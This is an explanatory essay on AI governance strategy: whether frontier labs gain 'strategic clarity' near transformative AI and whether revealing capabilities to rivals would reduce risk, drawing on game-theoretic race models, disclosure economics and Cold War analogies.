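# Crunch time in AI development: strategic clarity and revealing capabilities to rivals

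## What the idea claims and the concepts it uses

In writing on AI strategy, crunch time is the last period before someone deploys transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Some writers call it the endgame, and estimates of its length range from months to a few years. The central actors are the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. People who write about crunch time often see it as dangerous. One line of thought, which developed in forum posts between 2021 and 2023, concerns what the labs will know when crunch time arrives and how they could use that knowledge.

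*AI endgame*, a short forum post with a thread of replies, claims that AI labs are likely to be better informed in the endgame of AI development than they were before. It compares them to board game players, who can usually calculate what follows from a move in an endgame but have to rely on rules of thumb earlier. Labs will be more aware of the risks, know which labs lead and roughly by how much, and have a better idea of how much a small lead matters. The post uses "strategic clarity" to mean good knowledge of these things. Such clarity could make a pause attractive to a lab that had every reason to reject one earlier.

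Based on this claim, the author proposes that a lab considering whether to deploy a powerful model could demonstrate to rivals that the model exists and ask them to be partly transparent too. This option becomes available only in the endgame, the author holds, presumably because a lab has nothing of the kind to show before then. The author also thinks a refined version "could be a big deal". Refining it would mean deciding who inspects the model and what rivals must do in return.

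The objection is that the clearer period may never come. One commenter in the same thread replied that it would not come if new capabilities kept emerging unpredictably as labs built larger models, or if progress depended on insights that nobody has had yet. Another reader thought war or elections were a better comparison than board games, and was not sure that anyone sees more clearly towards the end of a war or an election. The author then retreated to the much weaker claim that people should plan for the possibility of a clearer period. Such a period may be worth planning for even if it is improbable, and how chess players behave is poor evidence of how companies behave.

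A lab might also gain clarity about some questions before others. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, warned that the safety of an AI system may be extremely difficult to measure, even for people who understand its technical details. A lab could then know exactly how many weeks ahead it is without knowing whether its model is dangerous.

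### A period can matter without being clear

The endgame post suggests that "crunch time" is probably a better name than "endgame", which invites labs to think of one another as opponents. It also notes that people often use "crunch time" to mean that a period is important, which is different from clarity. "Endgame" is also ambiguous. A contributor quoted in another forum post, *What distinguishes “early”, “mid” and “end” games?*, describes the end of a chess game as the phase with few pieces left, a known goal and a roughly predictable course. He then says the endgame in AI begins when AI systems themselves become real players, although the course of events may not be predictable at that point.

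The term for the other property, a hinge, comes from moral philosophy. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", having made much the same claim in 1984, and the EA Forum's *Hinge of history* entry defines the hinge as a time in which humanity has disproportionate influence over the long-term future. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tried to make this testable by measuring a time's influence as the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. He concluded that ours is quite unlikely to be the most influential time ever. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that this is a different claim from Parfit's, because Parfit's hinge is a time of danger that humanity may not survive, while MacAskill's version assumes an astronomical number of people still to come. Roussos, Adler and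 colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, tested six existing definitions and one of their own against three criteria, found that none fully met them all, and advised people to argue about specific risks and decisions instead. The argument about crunch time needs only a minimal definition, in which a hinge period is one when actions affect the long-run outcome unusually strongly, whether or not the actors know it.

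MacAskill gives an example of a hinge without clarity: a hunter-gatherer who had the opportunity to shape the whole future of the human race but was in no position to know it. MacAskill calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because his measure of influence depends partly on what people understand. An AI lab would be in the hunter-gatherer's position if it trained a model able to cause a catastrophe, ran no test that could reveal this, and released the model on schedule. There can also be clarity without a hinge. Two chess players may both see that their endgame is a draw and be unable to change that. Two firms whose translation software is scored on the same public test every quarter know who leads and by how much, but which firm leads makes no difference in the long run.

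If crunch time is merely a hinge, that is a reason to work harder when it comes, but not to expect labs to coordinate better than before. The proposal to reveal capabilities to rivals requires strategic clarity as well. MacAskill's arithmetic on the value of information suggests what that clarity might be worth. Suppose the right decision yields 1 unit of value and the wrong one yields nothing. Someone with a 60% chance of deciding rightly should give up as much as 0.2 units for evidence that raises the chance to 80%. The same reasoning favours leaving some decisions to a better-informed successor, as long as the options are still open by then.

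Whether a period has strategic clarity also depends on whose knowledge counts. Mogensen found MacAskill inconsistent on this point. MacAskill computes expected value with present-day beliefs, but argues that people in 1600 had little influence because of what they did not know. For labs, the knowledge that counts has to be their own, at the time they decide. If a historian later found that the facts had been scattered across three companies, the period would still not count as one of strategic clarity.

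### Two labs, six months apart

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example. Suppose Lab A finishes training a model in January and Lab B, on its present course, will have an equally capable model in July. Lab A's lead time, the time Lab B would need to reach the point where Lab A is now, is six months. Suppose also that the model is a critical model, one powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it is unsafe.

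The alignment tax is the extra time, extra money or lost performance involved in making a model safe. Lab A may need additional months of testing and retraining, or may have to accept a less capable product. If the tax is four months, Lab A can finish the safety work and deploy in May, two months before Lab B has a comparable model, but it will have used up four months of its lead that it can't use for the next model. If the tax is nine months, Lab A would not be ready until October. Lab B could have deployed an unsafe equivalent in July, and Lab A's precautions would not have protected anyone from it. In that case, Lab A needs Lab B to slow down as well.

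If we add Lab C, one month behind Lab A, and Lab D, two months behind, the world becomes more multipolar, meaning more labs are near the frontier and the gaps between them are smaller. Lab A's lead over its nearest rival shrinks from six months to one, so it would lose that lead if it alone took on even the four-month tax. Any agreement to go slower now needs all four labs to sign.

These numbers rest on the assumption that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption but acknowledge that it may be false, because a company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a leader that is far ahead has less incentive to trade safety for speed.

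### The prisoner's dilemma and what ignorance adds to it

When Lab A cannot bear the tax alone, its situation can resemble the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. In the table, each lab either takes the time to make its model safe or races. Each cell shows illustrative payoffs, with Lab A's first and Lab B's second.

| | Lab B takes the time | Lab B races |
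|---|---|---|
| **Lab A takes the time** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B takes the time, Lab A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by taking the time and 1 by racing. Lab A gets more by racing either way, and since Lab B faces the same choice, both race and each gets 1 instead of 3. Askell and colleagues describe how an AI company that spends less on safety to move faster improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others an incentive to cut their safety spending too. They use "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies that cooperate can still compete in everything else.

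In the game as it stands, each lab does better by racing even if it can see exactly what the other is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry notes that the argument for defecting, which here means racing, requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that Lab B takes the time. Lab A then expects 3*p* from taking the time and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from racing, so racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is. Knowledge can help only if it changes the payoffs or the structure of the game.

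Replacing both 4s in the table with 2s, so that racing against a careful rival pays less than being careful together, turns the game into a stag hunt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists this game with the same payoffs among the classic social dilemmas. It separates two motives for defecting: greed, which is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear, which is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Both equal 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above. In the stag hunt greed falls to −1, so fear is the only remaining motive for defecting. Lab A now expects 3*p* from taking the time and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Its best choice therefore depends on what it believes about Lab B, and it should take the time whenever *p* is above one half. Two careful labs that each see only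 a 40% chance that the other is careful will both race because they have misjudged each other.

This suggests that the parts of strategic clarity have different effects. Awareness of risk could move labs from the first game to the second, because if Lab A comes to think that winning with an unsafe model would ruin it too, it sees less to gain from racing alone. Knowledge of the rival matters mostly after that shift.

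A lab's fear of being overtaken depends directly on what it knows about its lead. Lab A could accept the four-month tax without anyone's help if it knew that it was six months ahead. But suppose it thinks a lead of one month is just as likely as a lead of six. Accepting the tax then carries an even chance of losing first place, so Lab A may well race when it doesn't need to. Lab B can make the same mistake if it is behind but believes it is level. Askell and colleagues observe that a race to the bottom does not depend on accurate information, because companies can act on what they expect their rivals to be doing. Better information can also confirm Lab A's fear, if the true lead is one month. Formal race models published from 2016 onwards cover what happens when rivals know each other's position.

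Ignorance also does harm when the game repeats, because a lab can reward or punish what its rival did last time only if it can find out what that was. The simplest such policy is to cooperate until the other side defects, then defect forever. Against a rival following this policy, with the payoffs in the table, a lab that keeps cooperating gets 3 per round, while one that cheats gets 4 once and 1 per round afterwards. Cooperating is then at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is at least one third. If neither lab can tell whether the other skipped its safety tests, neither can punish cheating, and this calculation no longer holds.

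A difficulty for the idea of crunch time is that labs may see more near the end, but fewer rounds of interaction remain. Askell and colleagues remark that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development may resemble a one-time game more than a repeated one, which reduces the incentive to cooperate. A clearer view of a rival is worth less to a lab that will have no later chance to respond.

Deciding whether to disclose capabilities poses much the same dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also illustrates the dilemma with two people who each prefer the other's cap. Both gain from swapping, but each gains more by getting the other's cap and keeping their own. Similarly, Lab B might prefer to learn what Lab A has built without revealing anything itself. Lab A can limit its exposure by disclosing in stages and continuing only when Lab B discloses something in return. Otherwise,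 it has to hope that the demonstration alone makes the danger clear enough to change what Lab B wants.

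## 2016 to 2022: models of what happens when rivals know each other's position

Accurate knowledge of a rival can make a lab slow down or speed up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model to work out when each happens. The paper began as a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. They were surprised to find that disaster became more likely as teams learned more about each other's capabilities and their own. The model's numbers are less discouraging for the later proposal that a leading lab should reveal its capabilities than this result suggests.

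### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, each team has a capability, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest performance builds the AI first, and then only that team's safety level matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

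A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

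Suppose Lab A is ahead of Lab B in capability by a gap *g*, and both know it. Lab A chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, Lab B has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *g*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *g*. If it lets Lab A win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. Lab B therefore does better by overtaking when *s* − *g* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *g*/*e*. Lab A's best choice is a safety level of *g*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, because a higher level would lead Lab B to overtake it and a lower one would add risk without being needed to win.

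With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.2 leads to a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster, while a gap of 0.8 leads to a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% risk. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level that a given gap allows, so the risk at a gap of 0.2 would fall to 60%.

### What each lab knows

For comparison, suppose that neither lab knows any capability, including its own. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. Both labs then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. If Lab A reduces its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*, and each extra win is worth *s*, so it gains *ds*. But in the half of all races that it would have won anyway, its chance of success falls by *d*, so it loses *d*/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* is 0.5, so the risk is 50% whatever the true gap in capability.

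If both labs learn both capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 80% when the gap is 0.2 and falls from 50% to 20% when the gap is 0.8. Small gaps are more common. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by less than a half three times out of four, and by one third on average. The leader's safety level therefore averages one third, and the average risk is about 67%.

In an intermediate case, each lab knows its own capability but not its rival's. With the same enmity and the same range, each lab chooses a safety level of half its capability. A lab with a capability of 0.9 will probably win and can choose a safety level of 0.45, while a lab with a capability of 0.2 has to take more risk to compete and chooses 0.1. The more capable lab always wins. Its capability averages two thirds and its safety level one third, so the risk is again about 67%.

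These figures agree with the paper's general formulas. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and *µ*, where *µ* is no greater than *e*, the risk is 1 − *µ*/(2*e*) if neither team knows either capability, 1 − 2*µ*/(3(1 + *e*)) if each team knows only its own, and 1 − *µ*/(3*e*) if both teams know both capabilities. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risks are 50%, 67% and 67%.

In this example, the whole increase in risk comes from labs learning their own capability. Disclosure to the rival adds nothing on average, although it makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers at the time were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs in crunch time would presumably have learned a good deal about that difficulty from training their own models.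 For a lab considering disclosure, the relevant effect is that of others learning its capability, which depends on enmity and on the range of capabilities. A wider range means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each lab knows only its own | Both labs know both |
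|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is always lowest when no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own. If each lab already knows its own capability, sharing that information with rivals reduces risk when enmity is low and cutting corners makes a big difference to who wins, but increases risk when skill matters more. A lab that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so a dangerous winner requires every lab to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as the range of possible capabilities widens. When all labs know each other's capabilities, two strong labs that happen to be close in capability are enough to produce a dangerous winner.

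Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share more when enmity is low and skill matters little, and should otherwise keep their knowledge secret. They added that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that teams may need to reach an agreement. They also suggested reducing enmity, for example through joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 80% when teams know nothing about capabilities and 83% in the other two cases. Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

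The model makes some strong assumptions. Each lab knows exactly how much safety it gains for the performance it gives up, whereas Askell and colleagues warned that safety may be extremely difficult to measure. The labs choose once and can't promise each other anything. The lab with the better performance always wins, however small its lead, which is why close rivals are so willing to sacrifice safety.

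### When a small lead does not settle the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the better performer always wins. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous technology and added a parameter, decisiveness, for how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is decisiveness and *d* is the difference in performance, the better performer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). At a decisiveness of 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 10 and more than 99% at 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

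Lower decisiveness can reduce the risk between close rivals and raise it between distant ones. With an enmity of 1 and two labs that know each other's capability, the risk is 80% for a capability gap of 0.2 and 20% for a gap of 0.8 if the better performer always wins. Solving the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues for a decisiveness of 4 gives about 48% and 25%. The close rivals become much safer because cutting corners no longer improves either lab's chance of winning by much. With the large gap, the leader raises its safety level from 0.8 to about 0.9, but the laggard chooses only about 0.35 and now wins more than a quarter of the time.

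Disclosure therefore has two opposing effects. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and rivals who learn they are close cut corners to win. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the world is safer when both sides know both capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only up to a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Above that level, knowing both capabilities makes the world more dangerous than knowing only one's own. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

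Nobody knows how decisive the race between AI labs is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. They suggest that it is high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and that it rises as a race goes on. Their main evidence is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the US government could accurately forecast how long a bomb would take, and it spent much more on speed.

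Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that private knowledge is safer in the final stages of a race, which is a serious difficulty for the proposal that labs reveal their capabilities to rivals in crunch time. High decisiveness in their model also represents clarity about how research capability turns into success. Strategic clarity includes knowing how much a small lead matters, and a lab that has it may well learn that a small lead matters a great deal. If progress stays unpredictable until the end, disclosure is less likely to start a sprint, but labs will also lack the clarity that was supposed to make disclosure useful.

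Clarity about the danger has the opposite effect. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the harm from a disaster vary between states, they found that expected safety rises or stays the same as the average harm increases, whatever the two sides know about each other's capabilities. A demonstration that convinced Lab B that an unsafe model would be disastrous could therefore do some good even if it also showed that the race was close. The effect is weaker when only one side is convinced, because a state that fears disaster chooses less safety against a reckless rival than against a cautious one.

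In the original model, a lab that comes second harms nobody. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels, with the winner's counting for at least half. If the winner's level is 0.9, the loser's is 0.3 and both count equally, overall safety is 0.6. Risk rises with the loser's weight, partly because losers tend to be the weaker competitors who have cut the most corners, and partly because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and so invests less in safety. This version seems closer to the situation of AI labs, since a company that reaches some capability three months after its rival will probably still deploy its model.

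In at least one model, close rivals are not always the dangerous ones. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. When hostility between the rivals is only moderate, or the one behind is weak, it deploys the unsafe technology only if it draws level with the leader. A very hostile laggard that is close behind uses the technology despite the risk, and the risk to both sides can then fall if it catches up. Helping a laggard catch up might therefore reduce risk in one model and increase it in another, so what Lab A should want Lab B to know depends on which model is closer to the truth.

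### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with episodes from the Cold War. They use the Space Race as an example of close rivals who can see each other's progress. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik I in October 1957, the US government had underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch he revived a delayed satellite project, and the first American satellite went up in January 1958. They use South Africa as an example of close rivals who cannot see each other's progress. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. They use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states that could build a bomb did not try, as an example of a wide and visible gap.

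Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how ignorance can drive a race when the gap between rivals is large. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly showing what it had. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so better information in 1957 might only have delayed the build-up.

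The Manhattan Project offers equally mixed evidence. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, which suggests that better intelligence could have changed at least one person's decision. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. Organisations may keep racing out of habit, or because they have found another reason to want to win. These cases are about states choosing weapons programmes, so they show that the model's mechanisms can occur, but not how often or whether companies respond the same way.

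### A pact to share knowledge

The models discussed so far let each side choose only once, so nobody can reward a rival's restraint or punish a broken promise. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager model a race that continues over many rounds. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries run them.

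In each round, two states decide whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a discovery, which brings immediate benefits, and may also cause an accident or other failure that harms both states. One of the discoveries will be transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which one. The state that develops it first receives a large benefit in every later round, and the other suffers a loss.

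Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both return to racing permanently. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach transformative AI first and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but steadily receives technology that the leader has already developed and tested.

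Whether both sides accept the pact depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the pact works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win anyway. They call this the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can make a deal easier. When they reduced the penalty for losing the race in the same example from 4 to 1, the laggard was willing to accept at any gap, but the leader no longer had enough to lose to make sharing worthwhile. In other cases, where ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any pact.

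Stafford and Trager find that the leader can sometimes pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but that this can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will want to start racing while it still has a chance, so the deal may collapse at the outset. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

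The pact can also hold without perfect monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if something goes wrong or the laggard openly uses its discoveries. The pact still holds for some parameter values, for instance when transformative AI is probably far off or failures do serious harm, because cheating is then not worthwhile. In another extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader instead shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work too, but it may break down if the leader happens to go a long time without a discovery and runs out of discoveries to share.

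Stafford and Trager argue that the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues comes less from knowing who is ahead than from knowing exactly what it takes to outdo a rival, and from assuming that doing slightly more wins the whole prize. In a race with many rounds, labs also need to know something about each other so that each can hold back only as long as its rivals do. That argument is strongest while nobody knows the remaining steps to transformative AI. In crunch time, labs may know more of those steps, and too few rounds may be left for a threat to resume racing to deter rivals much.

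The real-world precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. States without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager note that only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. However, they also report that one historian, Dane Swango, denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade, and that several studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons.

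A similar pact between AI labs would have to separate what the leader shares from what the laggard gives up. Nuclear inspectors can at least look for enriched uranium, but methods that improve an AI model's ordinary programming may also bring it closer to transformative AI. The theoretical model also has only two players. If Lab A shares its discoveries with Lab B, it still has to worry about Lab C, and each new member of the pact has to be close enough to matter but not so close that it would rather race. Sharing discoveries is also a much larger concession than revealing a capability, which requires only proof that a powerful model exists.

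### Whether labs would reveal their position voluntarily

None of these models explains why a lab would disclose its capability. Economists have a well-known argument that it might have no choice. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will tend to do so even if no law requires it.

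Suppose investors want to fund capable labs, capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and any lab can prove its capability at no cost. If all labs stay silent, investors assume each is average, at 0.5, so every lab above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Once those labs disclose, investors know that any silent lab is between 0 and 0.5 and treat it as 0.25, so every lab above 0.25 discloses too. This continues until only the weakest lab has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

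The argument holds only if investors can verify the claims, investors know that each lab has the information, proof costs little, and every lab wants others to think it more capable than it is. Khrushchev's boast failed the first condition because he offered no proof. In a race, the last condition can also fail, because rivals also see what labs disclose to investors.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why being seen to be ahead is not always an advantage. With an enmity of 1, a lab with a capability of 0.9 has a 45% chance of success against a rival at 0.7 if each knows only its own capability. If both know both capabilities, the gap is 0.2 and the stronger lab's chance falls to 20%. Against a rival at 0.1, openness would raise its chance from 45% to 80%. Averaged over all possible rivals, including stronger ones, its chance is about 40% with or without openness, so even a very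 capable lab has no reason on average to want general openness. A lab that disclosed alone would face a different calculation.

As a result, unravelling can stop halfway. Suppose Lab B would give up if it learned that Lab A was a year ahead, cut its safety tests if Lab A was two months ahead, and carry on as before if it were unsure. Lab A discloses its position if it is a year ahead and says nothing if it is two months ahead. It also says nothing if it is behind, to avoid alarming its investors. Lab B therefore cannot treat silence as a sign of weakness, and the cases in which knowledge would increase the danger most stay hidden. That may be fortunate, but it also means that voluntary disclosure will tend to come from leaders who are far ahead and may least need an agreement.

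Secrecy has other advantages. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a proof of concept can intensify competition, and that states often hide their capabilities to slow rivals down. They cite Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, who found that states may prefer to keep their military capabilities private to get a better bargain, even when this makes war more likely. States sometimes advertise their strength to deter others, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as an example. The Soviet test came only a year after the American one, so it is not clear that the American test deterred other states from building a hydrogen bomb.

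### Disclosure on condition that the other side discloses

If disclosure exposes a lab to its rival, the lab could insist that the rival disclose information too. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2022), studies agents that can make binding commitments that depend on each other, as computer programs could if they could read each other's code. An agent can commit to revealing its private information only if the other agent's commitment would make it do the same. Neither has to go first, so neither can get the other's information without revealing its own.

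They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. Efficient here means that, given everything both agents know, no alternative would make one better off without making the other worse off. The commitments can cover actions as well as information, which may matter more for AI labs. If Lab A and Lab B only exchange proof of their capabilities and discover a gap of 0.2, they are in the dangerous case, and knowing that the exchange was fair doesn't help. But Lab A could commit to disclosing its model and spending four months on safety work, provided that Lab B commits to do the same. Each lab would then learn how close the race is only after its rival had committed not to exploit that information.

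Companies cannot read each other's intentions the way programs can read each other's code, and a board can reverse a promise after a bad quarter. The nearest substitute is probably an outside assessor who releases nothing until both labs have submitted evidence. The assessor wouldn't need to publish the exact gap between the labs, and could confirm only that both models were powerful enough to trigger the agreed safety work. Someone would still have to check that the evidence was complete, since a lab could meet the condition with one model while withholding a stronger one.

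## 2021 to 2023: the claim that labs will see more clearly near the end

The race models describe how labs would act on accurate knowledge of each other, but not how they would get it. A few forum writers suggested that labs would gain much of this knowledge as transformative AI drew near. They arrived at the idea while considering how AI safety researchers should prepare for the last few years before then.

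### From crunch time to endgame

About a decade before those posts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, said that it was "crunch time for the whole human species". He compared it to the hour before a final exam, when students cram as much as they can. He meant a period that had already begun and could last for decades.

Eli Tyre narrowed the term in *How do we prepare for final crunch time* (2021), using "final crunch time" for the last few months to few years and "crunch time" for the whole of this century. He had heard people claim that most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, would happen in those final years. He reasoned that if this was true, the main job in 2021 was to equip whoever would do that work.

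Tyre expected those researchers to have better evidence than their predecessors. Alignment research in 2021 was mostly theoretical, partly because nobody had powerful systems to experiment on. Near the end, researchers would have systems similar in design to the ones they needed to make safe, and capable enough to fail in fairly realistic ways. But he also expected new AI research tools to arrive perhaps once a month or faster, and thought researchers would find the period frightening and disorienting. He suggested that they practise working for a week or a month with no regard to cost, and learn beforehand how much rest makes them most productive.

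Tyre later regretted his choice of words because, he wrote, readers had dropped the "final" and lost Yudkowsky's point that crunch time is now. He considered switching to "AI endgame", but that suggested to him the last steps of a grand strategy, taken with and against other players. "Crunch time" suggested people frantically trying to make sense of events and put together a passable solution, which he thought was closer to what people should prepare for. In this version, crunch time is almost the opposite of a period of strategic clarity, even though researchers know more about the AI systems in front of them.

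The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used the word "endgame" in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. By "endgame safety" Byrnes meant the safety work that people could not or did not do ahead of time, and so have to do just before, or even after, someone has algorithms powerful enough to get out of control. He thought some of this was unavoidable, because nobody can check a program for bugs before it exists. But he objected when people concluded from this that they should hurry towards the endgame to start the work, or that they should save their resources for later researchers who will know more.

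### What labs would have to learn

Tyre wrote about researchers learning about AI systems. In *AI endgame*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI governance, wrote about labs, which also learn about each other. He notes that the endgame in a board game may also leave players fewer moves to consider. A contributor to *What distinguishes “early”, “mid” and “end” games?* defined the endgame more exactly, as the part of a game in which a player can compute all the way to the end. In Scrabble, this happens when so few tiles are left in the bag that a player can think through all the relevant combinations.

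Scrabble becomes clear once the bag is empty because the hidden information runs out while the rules stay the same. AI development has no set point at which this happens. Whether labs will know more near the end depends on how they would gain what Stein-Perlman lists: awareness of the risk, and knowledge of who is leading, how long the lead is and how much being slightly ahead matters.

Labs would become aware of the risk through tests of powerful models, and through accidents and near misses. Being near the end helps, because a lab cannot test a model that does not exist yet. But someone has to design a test that can detect the danger, and the lab has to believe the result. Byrnes adds that some prominent AI researchers kept dismissing basic safety arguments for years after hearing good replies to their objections, so evidence may take a long time to change minds. Stein-Perlman himself noted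 in 2023 that some events could make the power of AI obvious without making the risk obvious. A lab that had seen only the power might become more eager to move fast.

Labs learn who leads mainly from what their rivals release, and from customers, scores on public tests and employees who change jobs. These sources don't automatically improve as the end approaches. They get worse if labs keep their best models for internal use, because public rankings then cover only older models. There may also be no single leader, if one lab is ahead in programming and another in biology.

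It is harder for a lab to know how long its lead is than to know that it has one, because the length is partly a forecast of its rival's progress. Suppose Lab A's best model scores 100 on a capability scale and Lab B's scores 94. If Lab B gains one point a month, Lab A's lead time is six months. If Lab B has just begun using its own AI to speed up its research and now gains three points a month, the lead time is two months. Lab A could know both scores exactly and still not know which lead time is correct. If progress speeds up near the end, labs could be worse at converting the gap into months even if they measure their positions better than before.

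Labs may learn the value of a small lead last. Stein-Perlman has in mind something "threshold-y", a point past which being slightly ahead suddenly matters a great deal. A lab could study its earlier leads, for instance by checking whether being three months ahead with one model won it lasting customers. But it cannot infer that a threshold exists from races that never reached it, and nobody has seen a race to transformative AI finish. Being near the end therefore probably helps labs most in recognizing the risk and least in judging the value of a small lead, which in the race models determines whether openness is dangerous.

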